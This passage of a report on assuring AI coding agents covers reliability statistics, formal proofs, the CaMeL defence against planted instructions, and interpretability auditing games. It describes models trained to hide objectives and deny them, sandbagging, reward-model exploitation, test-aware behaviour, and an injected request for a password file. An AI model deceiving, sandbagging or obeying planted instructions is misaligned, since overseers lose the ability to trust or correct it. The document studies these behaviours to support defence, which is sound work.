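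Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more practical use of prior confidence. If careful engineering makes people 95% confident that a system has no faults, then n hours of testing without a failure justify expecting about 10n more. Even in the worst case, the chance of surviving those 10n hours is about 96%. But that chance was already at least 95% before the test, and with a prior of only 50%, the same test would guarantee just 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby would also keep gathering evidence while the system is in use. Ten thousand hours of testing can support the first 100,000 hours of use by a small fleet, and that experience then supports a longer period with more copies.

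This works for aircraft because engineers can justify the 95% by examining the design. Nobody can do that for a language model. It usually picks its words partly at random and gives almost any answer some small probability, so for most properties the chance that it never fails is close to zero.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that no method existed for confirming that complex software was extremely reliable before it had been used a great deal. They blamed a shortage of evidence, which better statistics could not fix. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are correct. They also denied the common claim that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on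 the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

The standards do not fully reflect this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

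Suppose a driverless taxi company's cars have driven about that far, 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

This would be strong evidence about injuries. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so we would expect about 200 in 270 million miles of human driving. A fall of 82% from a number that large is very unlikely to be luck. It could still be partly due to how the analyst decides which human drivers are comparable.

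The same miles would provide much less evidence about deaths, since only about three would be expected at the human rate. If the company's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the upper bound would be 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, practically the same as the human rate. A single death would raise the bound to about 1.8, even if another driver caused the crash. The national rate also includes fast rural roads, so a fair comparison may need more miles if the taxis drive mostly in cities.

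A driverless car that injures fewer people than human drivers do probably also kills fewer, but its ratio of injuries to deaths may differ from theirs. It might avoid nearly all the low-speed collisions that people cause and still have a rare fault that appears only at high speed.

Matching human drivers may not be enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public could demand cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even a tenth of Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths. To show a hundredfold improvement, a fleet would need to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death, about a hundred times the taxi company's total.

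### Assumptions that language models break

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the test inputs resemble real use, that the system stays the same and that nobody is trying to make it fail. The third assumption is doubtful for a driverless fleet if its operator keeps updating the cars, and all four can be false for language models.

Suppose a developer runs 100 prompts 1,000 times each and sees no failures. The developer has tested only 100 prompts, so up to 3% of prompts could be dangerous. Counting the runs as 100,000 independent trials would lower that bound to 3 in 100,000, but this would be a mistake because repeating a prompt doesn't test any others. If one prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail every time, a set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, and repeating that set will never reveal the failure.

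The opposite mistake is to run many prompts only once each. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 plainly harmful requests. With one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at every step, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%. More sampling could also change which of two models looked safer.

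Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So a test set that covers the right topics but misses how people phrase their requests may give a badly wrong estimate of how often the model answers harmfully. Test results also fail to represent real use when a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, and no choice of prompts fully solves that problem.

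A developer that replaces its model every few months also has to decide how much of the old model's test record applies to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and retraining changes far more than a bug fix does. The average failure rate on ordinary prompts, however large the sample, is also little evidence of how a model will behave when an attacker searches for the worst prompt.

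### Estimating failures before they happen

Since waiting for rare failures takes too long, researchers have looked for ways to estimate their frequency from smaller tests.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an old statistical method, to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives such answers far more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely in the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one, so 50 harmful answers in 500 samples would mean a true rate of one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method still needs a reliable judge of which answers are harmful, and the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the real model.

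Testing estimates the risk for prompts the developer already has. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. They measured the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability was tiny, and looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the set gets larger.

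In their model, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third each time:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance of failure on the worst prompt |
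| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across their settings, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. To save computing power, in most experiments they tracked the probability of one particular harmful answer rather than of every harmful answer.

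This is useful for a developer moving from a small trial to a wide release. But the forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study users whose prompts change or attackers who adapt. The method also works only if the highest probabilities measured in the test help predict those at larger scale. If an agent sabotages code only when it sees one company's name, testing prompts without that name may not help predict the sabotage.

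### The Alignment Research Center's attempt to do without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to calculate the chance of a rare failure from a model's weights. Its approach grew out of heuristic arguments, which are estimates that rest on plausible but unproved assumptions. This sense of "heuristic" differs from the one in this report's title. The usual assumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to link them.

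Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. Someone who samples 1,000 numbers and finds that 530 do would guess 53%. ARC's kind of estimator starts at 50% and, without a reason to treat one number as evidence about another, corrects only for the 1,000 it has checked, so its answer stays almost exactly 50%. The principle is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, which matters for a model that may have learned to behave well only in tests.

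ARC first tried the idea on trained models. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals still beat simple sampling, but the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

The main result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start with a known, bell-shaped distribution of inputs and, without running any inputs through the network, calculate how each layer changes the distribution's average, spread and some finer features of its shape. For networks with four hidden layers, the method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. That is too few samples to give useful estimates for events much rarer than one in 5,700, but the method's typical error stayed below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

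Nobody would deploy a network with random weights. The method also gets worse with depth, and at eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. Training adds structure that the independence assumptions miss, so ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms during training. The Mike's-Eye View post says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC also needs a way to handle real-world inputs and a precise definition of the behaviour it wants.

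In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve its methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard". Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He adds in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. So a developer deciding what to assure this year can't count on ARC's approach.

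### When engineers can test every case

If a program has few enough possible inputs, engineers can try them all and need no statistics. A function that takes a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which a computer running a million tests a second can cover in 72 minutes. For a 64-bit number, the same computer would need about 585,000 years. Language models read text as word fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts.

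The company can design its approval service so that every case can be tested. Suppose the service bases each decision on four facts: which of 20 kinds of command the agent wants to run, on which of three databases, for which of ten staff roles, and whether the approval is missing, pending, valid or expired. That makes 2,400 combinations, and a test can check them all in seconds.

The result holds only if the decision depends on nothing else. If the service remembers earlier requests, engineers have to test every combination of memory and input. Something also has to turn the agent's command, which could be any text, into one of the 20 kinds. Exhaustive testing can't cover that step, though a formal proof might.

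### Where ordinary testing is enough

Testing works well when failures are frequent enough to count, visible enough to score and mild enough that the company can tolerate some while it measures them, as with lapses in house style.

Testing can measure fairly accurately how often the agent reports truthfully, if the company compares its reports with an independent log. If about 2% of reports are false, checking 8,400 of them would give the rate to within 0.3 percentage points, and the agent produces that many in a day. The company could then see whether a new version is better or worse, but it could not use the same sample to rule out a rare false report that hides a serious deletion.

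Flattery is common enough to test, but harder to score. A tester can show the agent the same plan twice, once as the user's work and once as a stranger's, and compare the ratings. A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a large difference. The company would still have to decide how much extra praise is too much.

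## Which properties can be proved, and at what price?

The approval service's decision depends on which of 2,400 combinations of facts holds, and a computer can test them all. The step before it is harder to check because it has to sort any text the agent might write into one of 20 kinds of command. A formal proof can cover this step by reasoning about all texts at once. Suppose engineers list 19 exact forms of command that can't delete anything, and the service treats every other text as a deletion. Then any text, including one nobody has thought of, either matches a listed form and can't delete anything or has to wait for approval.

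### What a proof needs

A proof like this needs a specification, a model and a checker. The specification is the exact statement to prove. For the deletion rule, it might be that whenever a command deletes a production table, a listed approver has approved that same command within the past hour. The model is a mathematical description of the software and its surroundings, such as what each database command does to the tables. The checker is a program that verifies that every step of the proof follows the rules of logic.

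People can let AI write proofs because a checker rejects any that are invalid. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, since the model has to try again. The checker is small and itself verified, but it could still have a bug that a language model might exploit. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now discuss new AI-written proofs with this possibility in mind.

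But a proof checker can't verify that the model matches the real system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore counts both this match and the soundness of the proof as part of what makes formal verification good evidence. If the company's model describes the database but omits the cloud provider's interface, which wiped the backups at PocketOS, the company could lose its data even with a valid proof.

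A case from April 2026 shows why it matters which parts of a program the proofs cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a program with proofs in Lean, a language for writing and checking them. A tester used Claude to attack the program and ran it 105 million times without finding any memory errors in its own code. The tester found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the support code that every Lean program relies on.

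The specification can also be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI model had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

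The deletion rule could fail in a similar way. Suppose it applies only to commands the service labels "destructive", and a bug prevents the service from ever applying that label. The agent could then delete any number of tables without violating the rule.

### Which of the seven properties have an exact statement

Whether a property can have an exact specification is a separate criterion from how severe its failures are. The company's seven properties differ widely on it:

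| Property | What someone can state exactly | What the statement leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Production data | No deletion without a matching approval | Whether the approver understood the request |
| (b) Secrets | No flow of labelled data to an outside destination | Secrets that nobody labelled |
| (c) Biological weapons | No output that contains an item on a fixed list | Help that avoids the listed items |
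| (d) Sabotage | What a particular piece of code must do | Harm in anything the specification omits |
| (e) Truthful reports | "All tests passed" appears only if the log agrees | Most of what the agent writes in free text |
| (f) Flattery | The same plan gets the same rating, whoever wrote it | Flattery in ordinary conversation |
| (g) House style | Layout | Whether a variable's name is helpful |

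Computer scientists have a strict definition of keeping secrets, called noninterference. A program satisfies it if any two runs with the same public data but different secrets produce identical output, so an outsider can learn nothing about the secrets from what leaves the program. Real systems need exceptions. Even a login page breaks this rule, because it responds differently to the right password and a wrong one, so each attempt reveals a little about the password. Engineers therefore have to specify which small leaks they accept.

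Sabotage has no such definition, since it depends on what the agent was trying to do and what honest work would have looked like. But the company can sometimes require proof of a property of the finished code instead. If people specify what a login check must do and the agent has to prove that its code meets the specification, the agent can't hide a weakness that violates the specification, whatever its intentions. It could still plant a weakness that the specification doesn't cover. This approach is also little help with research, where nobody knows the right result in advance.

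It is harder still to prove that a model will not help someone build a weapon. Whether an answer helps depends on what the person already knows and what other answers they have collected. The same paragraph about growing a virus may help both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker.

### The price of a proof, from seL4 to 123 libraries

For many years, seL4 was the standard example of how much work a proof takes. It is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, and it controls access to memory and hardware. Its proof shows that the C code behaves exactly as specified for every input. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, says the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code.

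People usually quote 20 person-years for the verification. Heiser (2009) counts 12 person-years for verifying the kernel and 10 for the frameworks it needed, out of 25 for the whole project. Heiser thought a repeat would take 6 person-years with those frameworks in place.

This was expensive, but perhaps less so than conventional evidence of similar strength. Heiser put the cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of an international security standard. Testing had found 16 bugs, and verification found about 460 more. Roughly 160 of those were in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification, which was the statement that people were trying to prove.

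AI has since made the proof itself far cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The starting point was a set of fuzz tests, which bombard a program with unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's proofs turned "no crash so far" into "no crash possible", within limits that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

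- the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library;
- for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code);
- each program is a single-threaded, self-contained binary for RISC-V chips, running on a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have shown this. The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a total 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, and Keles writes of a billion lines. Both are too long for anyone to read, but people don't need to read them if the proof checker is sound.

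Comparing the two projects by length or time alone is misleading, because Claude proved much less about each program. A library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy the no-crash property. Claude also had to patch bugs in some libraries first, and Anthropic published specifications it could not prove for other targets.

Google DeepMind's proofs about the messaging app Signal come closer to what users care about. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of several security properties, including forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the machine code the chip runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026),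 the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library.

The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the chip behaves. Reading them at 100 lines an hour would take a reviewer six and a half weeks. This review now probably takes more human effort than the proof, and AI reduces that effort less than it reduces the effort of proving.

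### What cheaper proofs change

At $6 million for 7,500 lines, seL4 cost $800 per verified line. If the company's approval service has 1,000 lines, verifying it at that rate would cost $800,000, which is more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited outside audit. If an AI model writes the proof instead, and an engineer who costs $300,000 a year spends six weeks on the specification and the model, the labour costs about $35,000, plus the cost of computing. The company might reasonably have relied on testing when the proof cost $800,000, but it should probably buy the proof at the lower price.

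Savings on this scale are plausible. Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from one proof language to another, with a proof that each translation was correct. The work took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. But the textbook already contained exact statements, whereas the company would have to write its own.

A proof about a RISC-V binary doesn't apply to the x86 chips in most company servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two firms believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running as a Linux process.

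Cheaper proofs therefore move some properties from heuristic treatment to assurance, but they don't help with a property that has no exact statement. For example, the company would still have no theorem to prove about biological weapons if proofs became another thousand times cheaper.

Developers may prove an easier property and keep the name of the harder one. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* gives an example in which a system counts as "truthful" if its data has a certificate and its search tool passes a test of recall, which is how often it finds the relevant documents. Both conditions are useful, but the system could meet them and still misreport what the documents say. Keles suggests that people say which properties of a piece of software they have verified, instead of saying they have verified the software. That would help here, because "we verified the search tool's recall"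 is a much more modest claim than "we verified truthfulness".

AI can also write specifications, but less reliably than it writes proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements past the automatic check, but only 60.5% kept their intended meaning. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a model of a real program and got back essentially the model from the original research paper, which had little to do with the program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification firm, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the examples support it.

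An agent that gets credit for finished proofs has a reason to weaken the statement it has to prove. In DeepMind's system, a person guides the agent that writes the specifications, and separate agents look for proofs of the approved specifications. The company should separate these roles in the same way, especially if it wants the proofs to protect against sabotage.

### Proofs about neural networks

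A property that can be stated exactly is not always easy to prove. For example, a rule against flattery can be stated as "the same plan gets the same rating, whoever wrote it", but proving it would require reasoning about the language model itself.

The property researchers usually prove about smaller neural networks is local robustness. For one picture that the network labels correctly, the proof shows that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. In many of these networks, each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. If it were settled which neurons did which, a tool could treat the whole network as a linear formula. But 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, about 10^90, which is too many to try one by one.

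Tools instead calculate a range for each neuron's output and split the problem into cases only where the ranges are too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons copy it, and the next neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero. A tool that treats the copies separately would give a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This range is sound, because it contains the true answer, but it is too wide to be useful. Better tools track the connection between the two neurons, though the ranges still tend to widen with every layer.

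An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools on shared problems. One long-standing set of problems uses networks with 300 neurons that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. A typical property is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, a particular score stays below a limit. Another set uses a much larger network, VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those problems concern small changes to individual pictures, so a proof about one picture doesn't cover any other.

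Proofs about the overall performance of transformers, the type of network behind language models, exist only for toy cases. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. Language models are many thousands of times larger, which is only part of the difficulty. A proof that holds for small changes to one prompt covers almost none of what users might type, and most safety properties have no formula that separates good outputs from bad ones.

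### Guarding a model that nobody can verify

The usual workaround is to prove something about a smaller program that limits what the model can do, and leave the model itself unproved. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, which seeks assurance for the AI itself through training, testing and internal safeguards. In the pure form of the dependability perspective, the safety case can't rely on the model behaving well, so the safety case for deletions would have to hold even if the agent tried to delete a table every minute.

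Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will themselves need AI, for example to recognise other vehicles on a road. They suggest guarding those guards with simpler or different systems, until the last layer is conventional software that engineers can fully assure. For deletions, the first guard can already be conventional software, but the filter for biological weapons has no obvious last layer of this kind.

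CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the idea to planted instructions. These are commands an attacker hides in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will obey them. Suppose an engineer asks the company's agent to read the latest bug report and send the log file it mentions to the person who filed it. But an attacker filed that report, and it asks for the company's password file instead.

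CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. One language model sees only the engineer's request and writes a short program: open the report, find the file name and the sender's address, read the file, send it.
2. A second model reads the report and extracts the name and address. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
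4. Before the file goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. The password file's label doesn't allow outside readers, so the interpreter blocks the message.

The attacker can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program did not receive the report, but can still change the file name, so the labels are necessary. Neither protection depends on how well the models resist manipulation.

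CaMeL makes agents less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. At those rates, the company's agent would fail 700 more of its 10,000 daily tasks. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. The company might accept these drawbacks for an agent that reads outside email and handles customer records, but not for one that only works on internal test code.

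CaMeL's guarantee comes from its design, but its interpreter was research code without a machine-checked proof. A bug in the interpreter could break the protection, and so could a policy that allows too much. The design also does little about the agent's own mistakes. If the first model misunderstands the engineer and writes a program that deletes a table, the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids it. Most of the incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue were mistakes of this kind, so the company would need the approval service as well. An attacker can also still put a lie in the bug report, which the agent may repeat to the engineer.

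### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend guarded designs far beyond databases and email. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what people don't know about it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

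The case for this proposal starts from the weaknesses of testing. A proof that covers every input leaves no dangerous input for an attacker to find, and a guard that checks every action works even if the model behaves well only in tests. In an earlier paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, went further and called provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They imagined machines that would not make DNA without a proof of safety.

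Andrew Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal tools on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tools could rule out certain design errors in the computer, but not failures caused by parachutes, dust or a broken transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of that risk.

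Dickson also doubts that anyone can build a good enough world model for the most serious threats. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered only 20 minutes, and the cell was a deliberately simple one. A person has about 36 trillion cells that are much more complicated, and predicting whether a new virus is harmful might require simulating them for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and compared proving that DNA is safe for humans to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

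In a published reply, one of the proposal's co-authors accepts that every guarantee is about a model of the world. But the model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value, and that limit may be enough for the proof. Researchers call this a sound overapproximation. The range from −0.2 to 0.2 in the neural network example was one, and so is the approval service's rule that every unrecognised command counts as a deletion. The co-author also proposes monitoring the system in use and switching to a trusted backup if reality departs from the model.

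The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't. So the critics who ask why anyone with a real guarantee would need monitoring seem unfair. But "guaranteed" is a misleading word for something that holds only while its assumptions do.

The reply works well for deletions and secrets. Treating unknown commands as deletions means the company must give some unnecessary approvals, but most useful work continues. The reply works much less well for sabotage, because any code change could conceal a weakness. A model that overapproximates sabotage would have to classify nearly every change as suspect, which would make the agent useless. An overapproximation helps only if the actions it wrongly forbids are a small share of the useful ones. Nobody has shown this for sabotage, flattery or truthful reporting in free text, and for these properties Dickson's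 objection about specifications seems right.

Biological weapons are a mixed case. Omohundro has answered the objection about DNA by saying that a safety board would approve a list of sequences and a verified gatekeeper would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else, so nobody would have to calculate which sequences are safe. Engineers could plausibly prove that such a gatekeeper follows its list. The proof would not show that the listed sequences are harmless, which would depend on the board's judgement, and laboratories would have to wait whenever they wanted something new. The proof would also apply only to the synthesis machine. The coding company's filter has to deal with advice in plain language, which no list of sequences covers.

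Bloomfield and Rushby called guaranteed safe AI speculative in 2025. The proofs of 2026 have made one part of it, AI that writes verified software, much more realistic. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supported that part even while criticising the rest. The proofs concern programs and chips, whose behaviour engineers can describe exactly, so they don't answer the objections about modelling people or diseases. The company can use the part that works to verify its approval service and its controls on data flow. It still needs some other kind of evidence about the model to address sabotage.

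## What do interpretability audits and outside audits add?

Such evidence can come from an interpretability audit, which examines the model's activations while it runs, or from an outside audit, in which people who don't work for the developer check the developer's claims.

### What an auditor can see inside a model

Each time a language model processes a token, every layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. An auditor records these lists and tries to work out what information they carry, using tools such as these:

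- A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations. The auditor collects activations from, say, honest and dishonest answers, and chooses weights that make the sum high for the dishonest ones. A high score on a new answer then suggests dishonesty.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The auditor labels each pattern by looking at the texts in which it appears.
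- An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to describe activations in words.
- Steering means adding a pattern to the activations while the model runs and watching how its behaviour changes.

Interpretability tools can help explain why a model did something. Suppose the agent reports that all tests passed when two had failed. Its report would read the same whether it misread the log or lied, but its activations may differ. The company would make the log clearer if the agent had misread it, but would investigate everything else the agent had reported if it had lied.

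Activations come without labels, so the auditor has to infer what a pattern means from the model's behaviour. A probe trained on lies that researchers requested may miss lies the model tells without being asked. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so a company that rents access to a model through an online service has to rely on the developer's audit.

Even a good probe is much more useful for common failures than for rare ones. Suppose it catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 2% of the agent's 10,000 daily reports are lies, the probe raises 180 correct alarms a day and 98 false ones. If the agent instead sabotages one task a day, staff have to find it among about 100 false alarms.

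### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would. The researchers planted the objective of exploiting flaws in reward models.

The researchers first trained the model on documents describing about fifty such flaws, most of them invented. In these documents, for example, reward models gave too much credit for an unusual naming style in Python code. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of the flaws. It also began to exploit the others, which it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to deny having this objective when asked. According to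 VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the work took several months.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with the weights and a sample of the training data all found it within the three days allowed. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the winning teams also had training data that described the flaws. One technique from the experiment, which needs neither the internals nor the training data, is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The model had learned not to reveal its secret when speaking as the assistant, but it may be more likely to reveal it when writing as the user. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing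 Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model so that other researchers could test their methods on it.

### How often later auditors succeeded

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore built AI agents that can repeat the investigation from the start. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one of these agents the same game, and it found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the audited model's internals and searching its training data were essential.

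A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

These agents were tested on only a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, a secret political loyalty and cheating on programming tests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

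| What the agent could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the openings of answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that draws out invented user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that draws out continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools did not use the models' activations. Steering towards honesty worsened the results because the models often confessed to things they hadn't done, and the agent followed these false leads.

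The internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Marks and colleagues' model had also learned its objective partly from documents, which may be one reason internal tools did so well in that game.

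A useful clue did not always lead the agent to the problem. In a model biased against AI regulation, ordinary chat revealed the bias in one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, compared with 14 for an activation oracle and 15 for the helper that wrote openings. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out patterns about the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

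The hardest models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training. Audits of them succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a future model with a hidden aim of its own would be more like these or the easy ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours may be easier to find because narrow training leaves clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

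Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested human auditors on five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

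Probes did better than reading transcripts in that game and pointed to deception in one guilty model. But the opposing team had given some innocent models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, and these set off the probes too. The auditors also found the probes' results hard to interpret and therefore to trust. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* covers only ten models and one team of auditors, so its scores don't reliably estimate a success rate.

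### Is internal evidence worth having if it is unreliable?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests when the kinds of request were not in the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This is a serious result against one popular tool, though linear probes also read the model's activations.

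Neel Nanda, who leads that team, argues more broadly in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools capture only part of what a network computes, and that an auditor can't tell whether the missing part matters. An auditor who finds no sign of deception therefore can't conclude that there is none. Nanda still recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because behavioural tests are unreliable too.

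Internal evidence can add to behavioural tests because it can fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, the company puts the chance of sabotage at 5% and its tests would expose only 10% of sabotaging agents, so a clean result lowers the risk to 4.5%. A second behavioural test that misses the same agents would not lower it further, but a clean result from an internal audit able to catch 40% of those agents would lower it to 2.8%.

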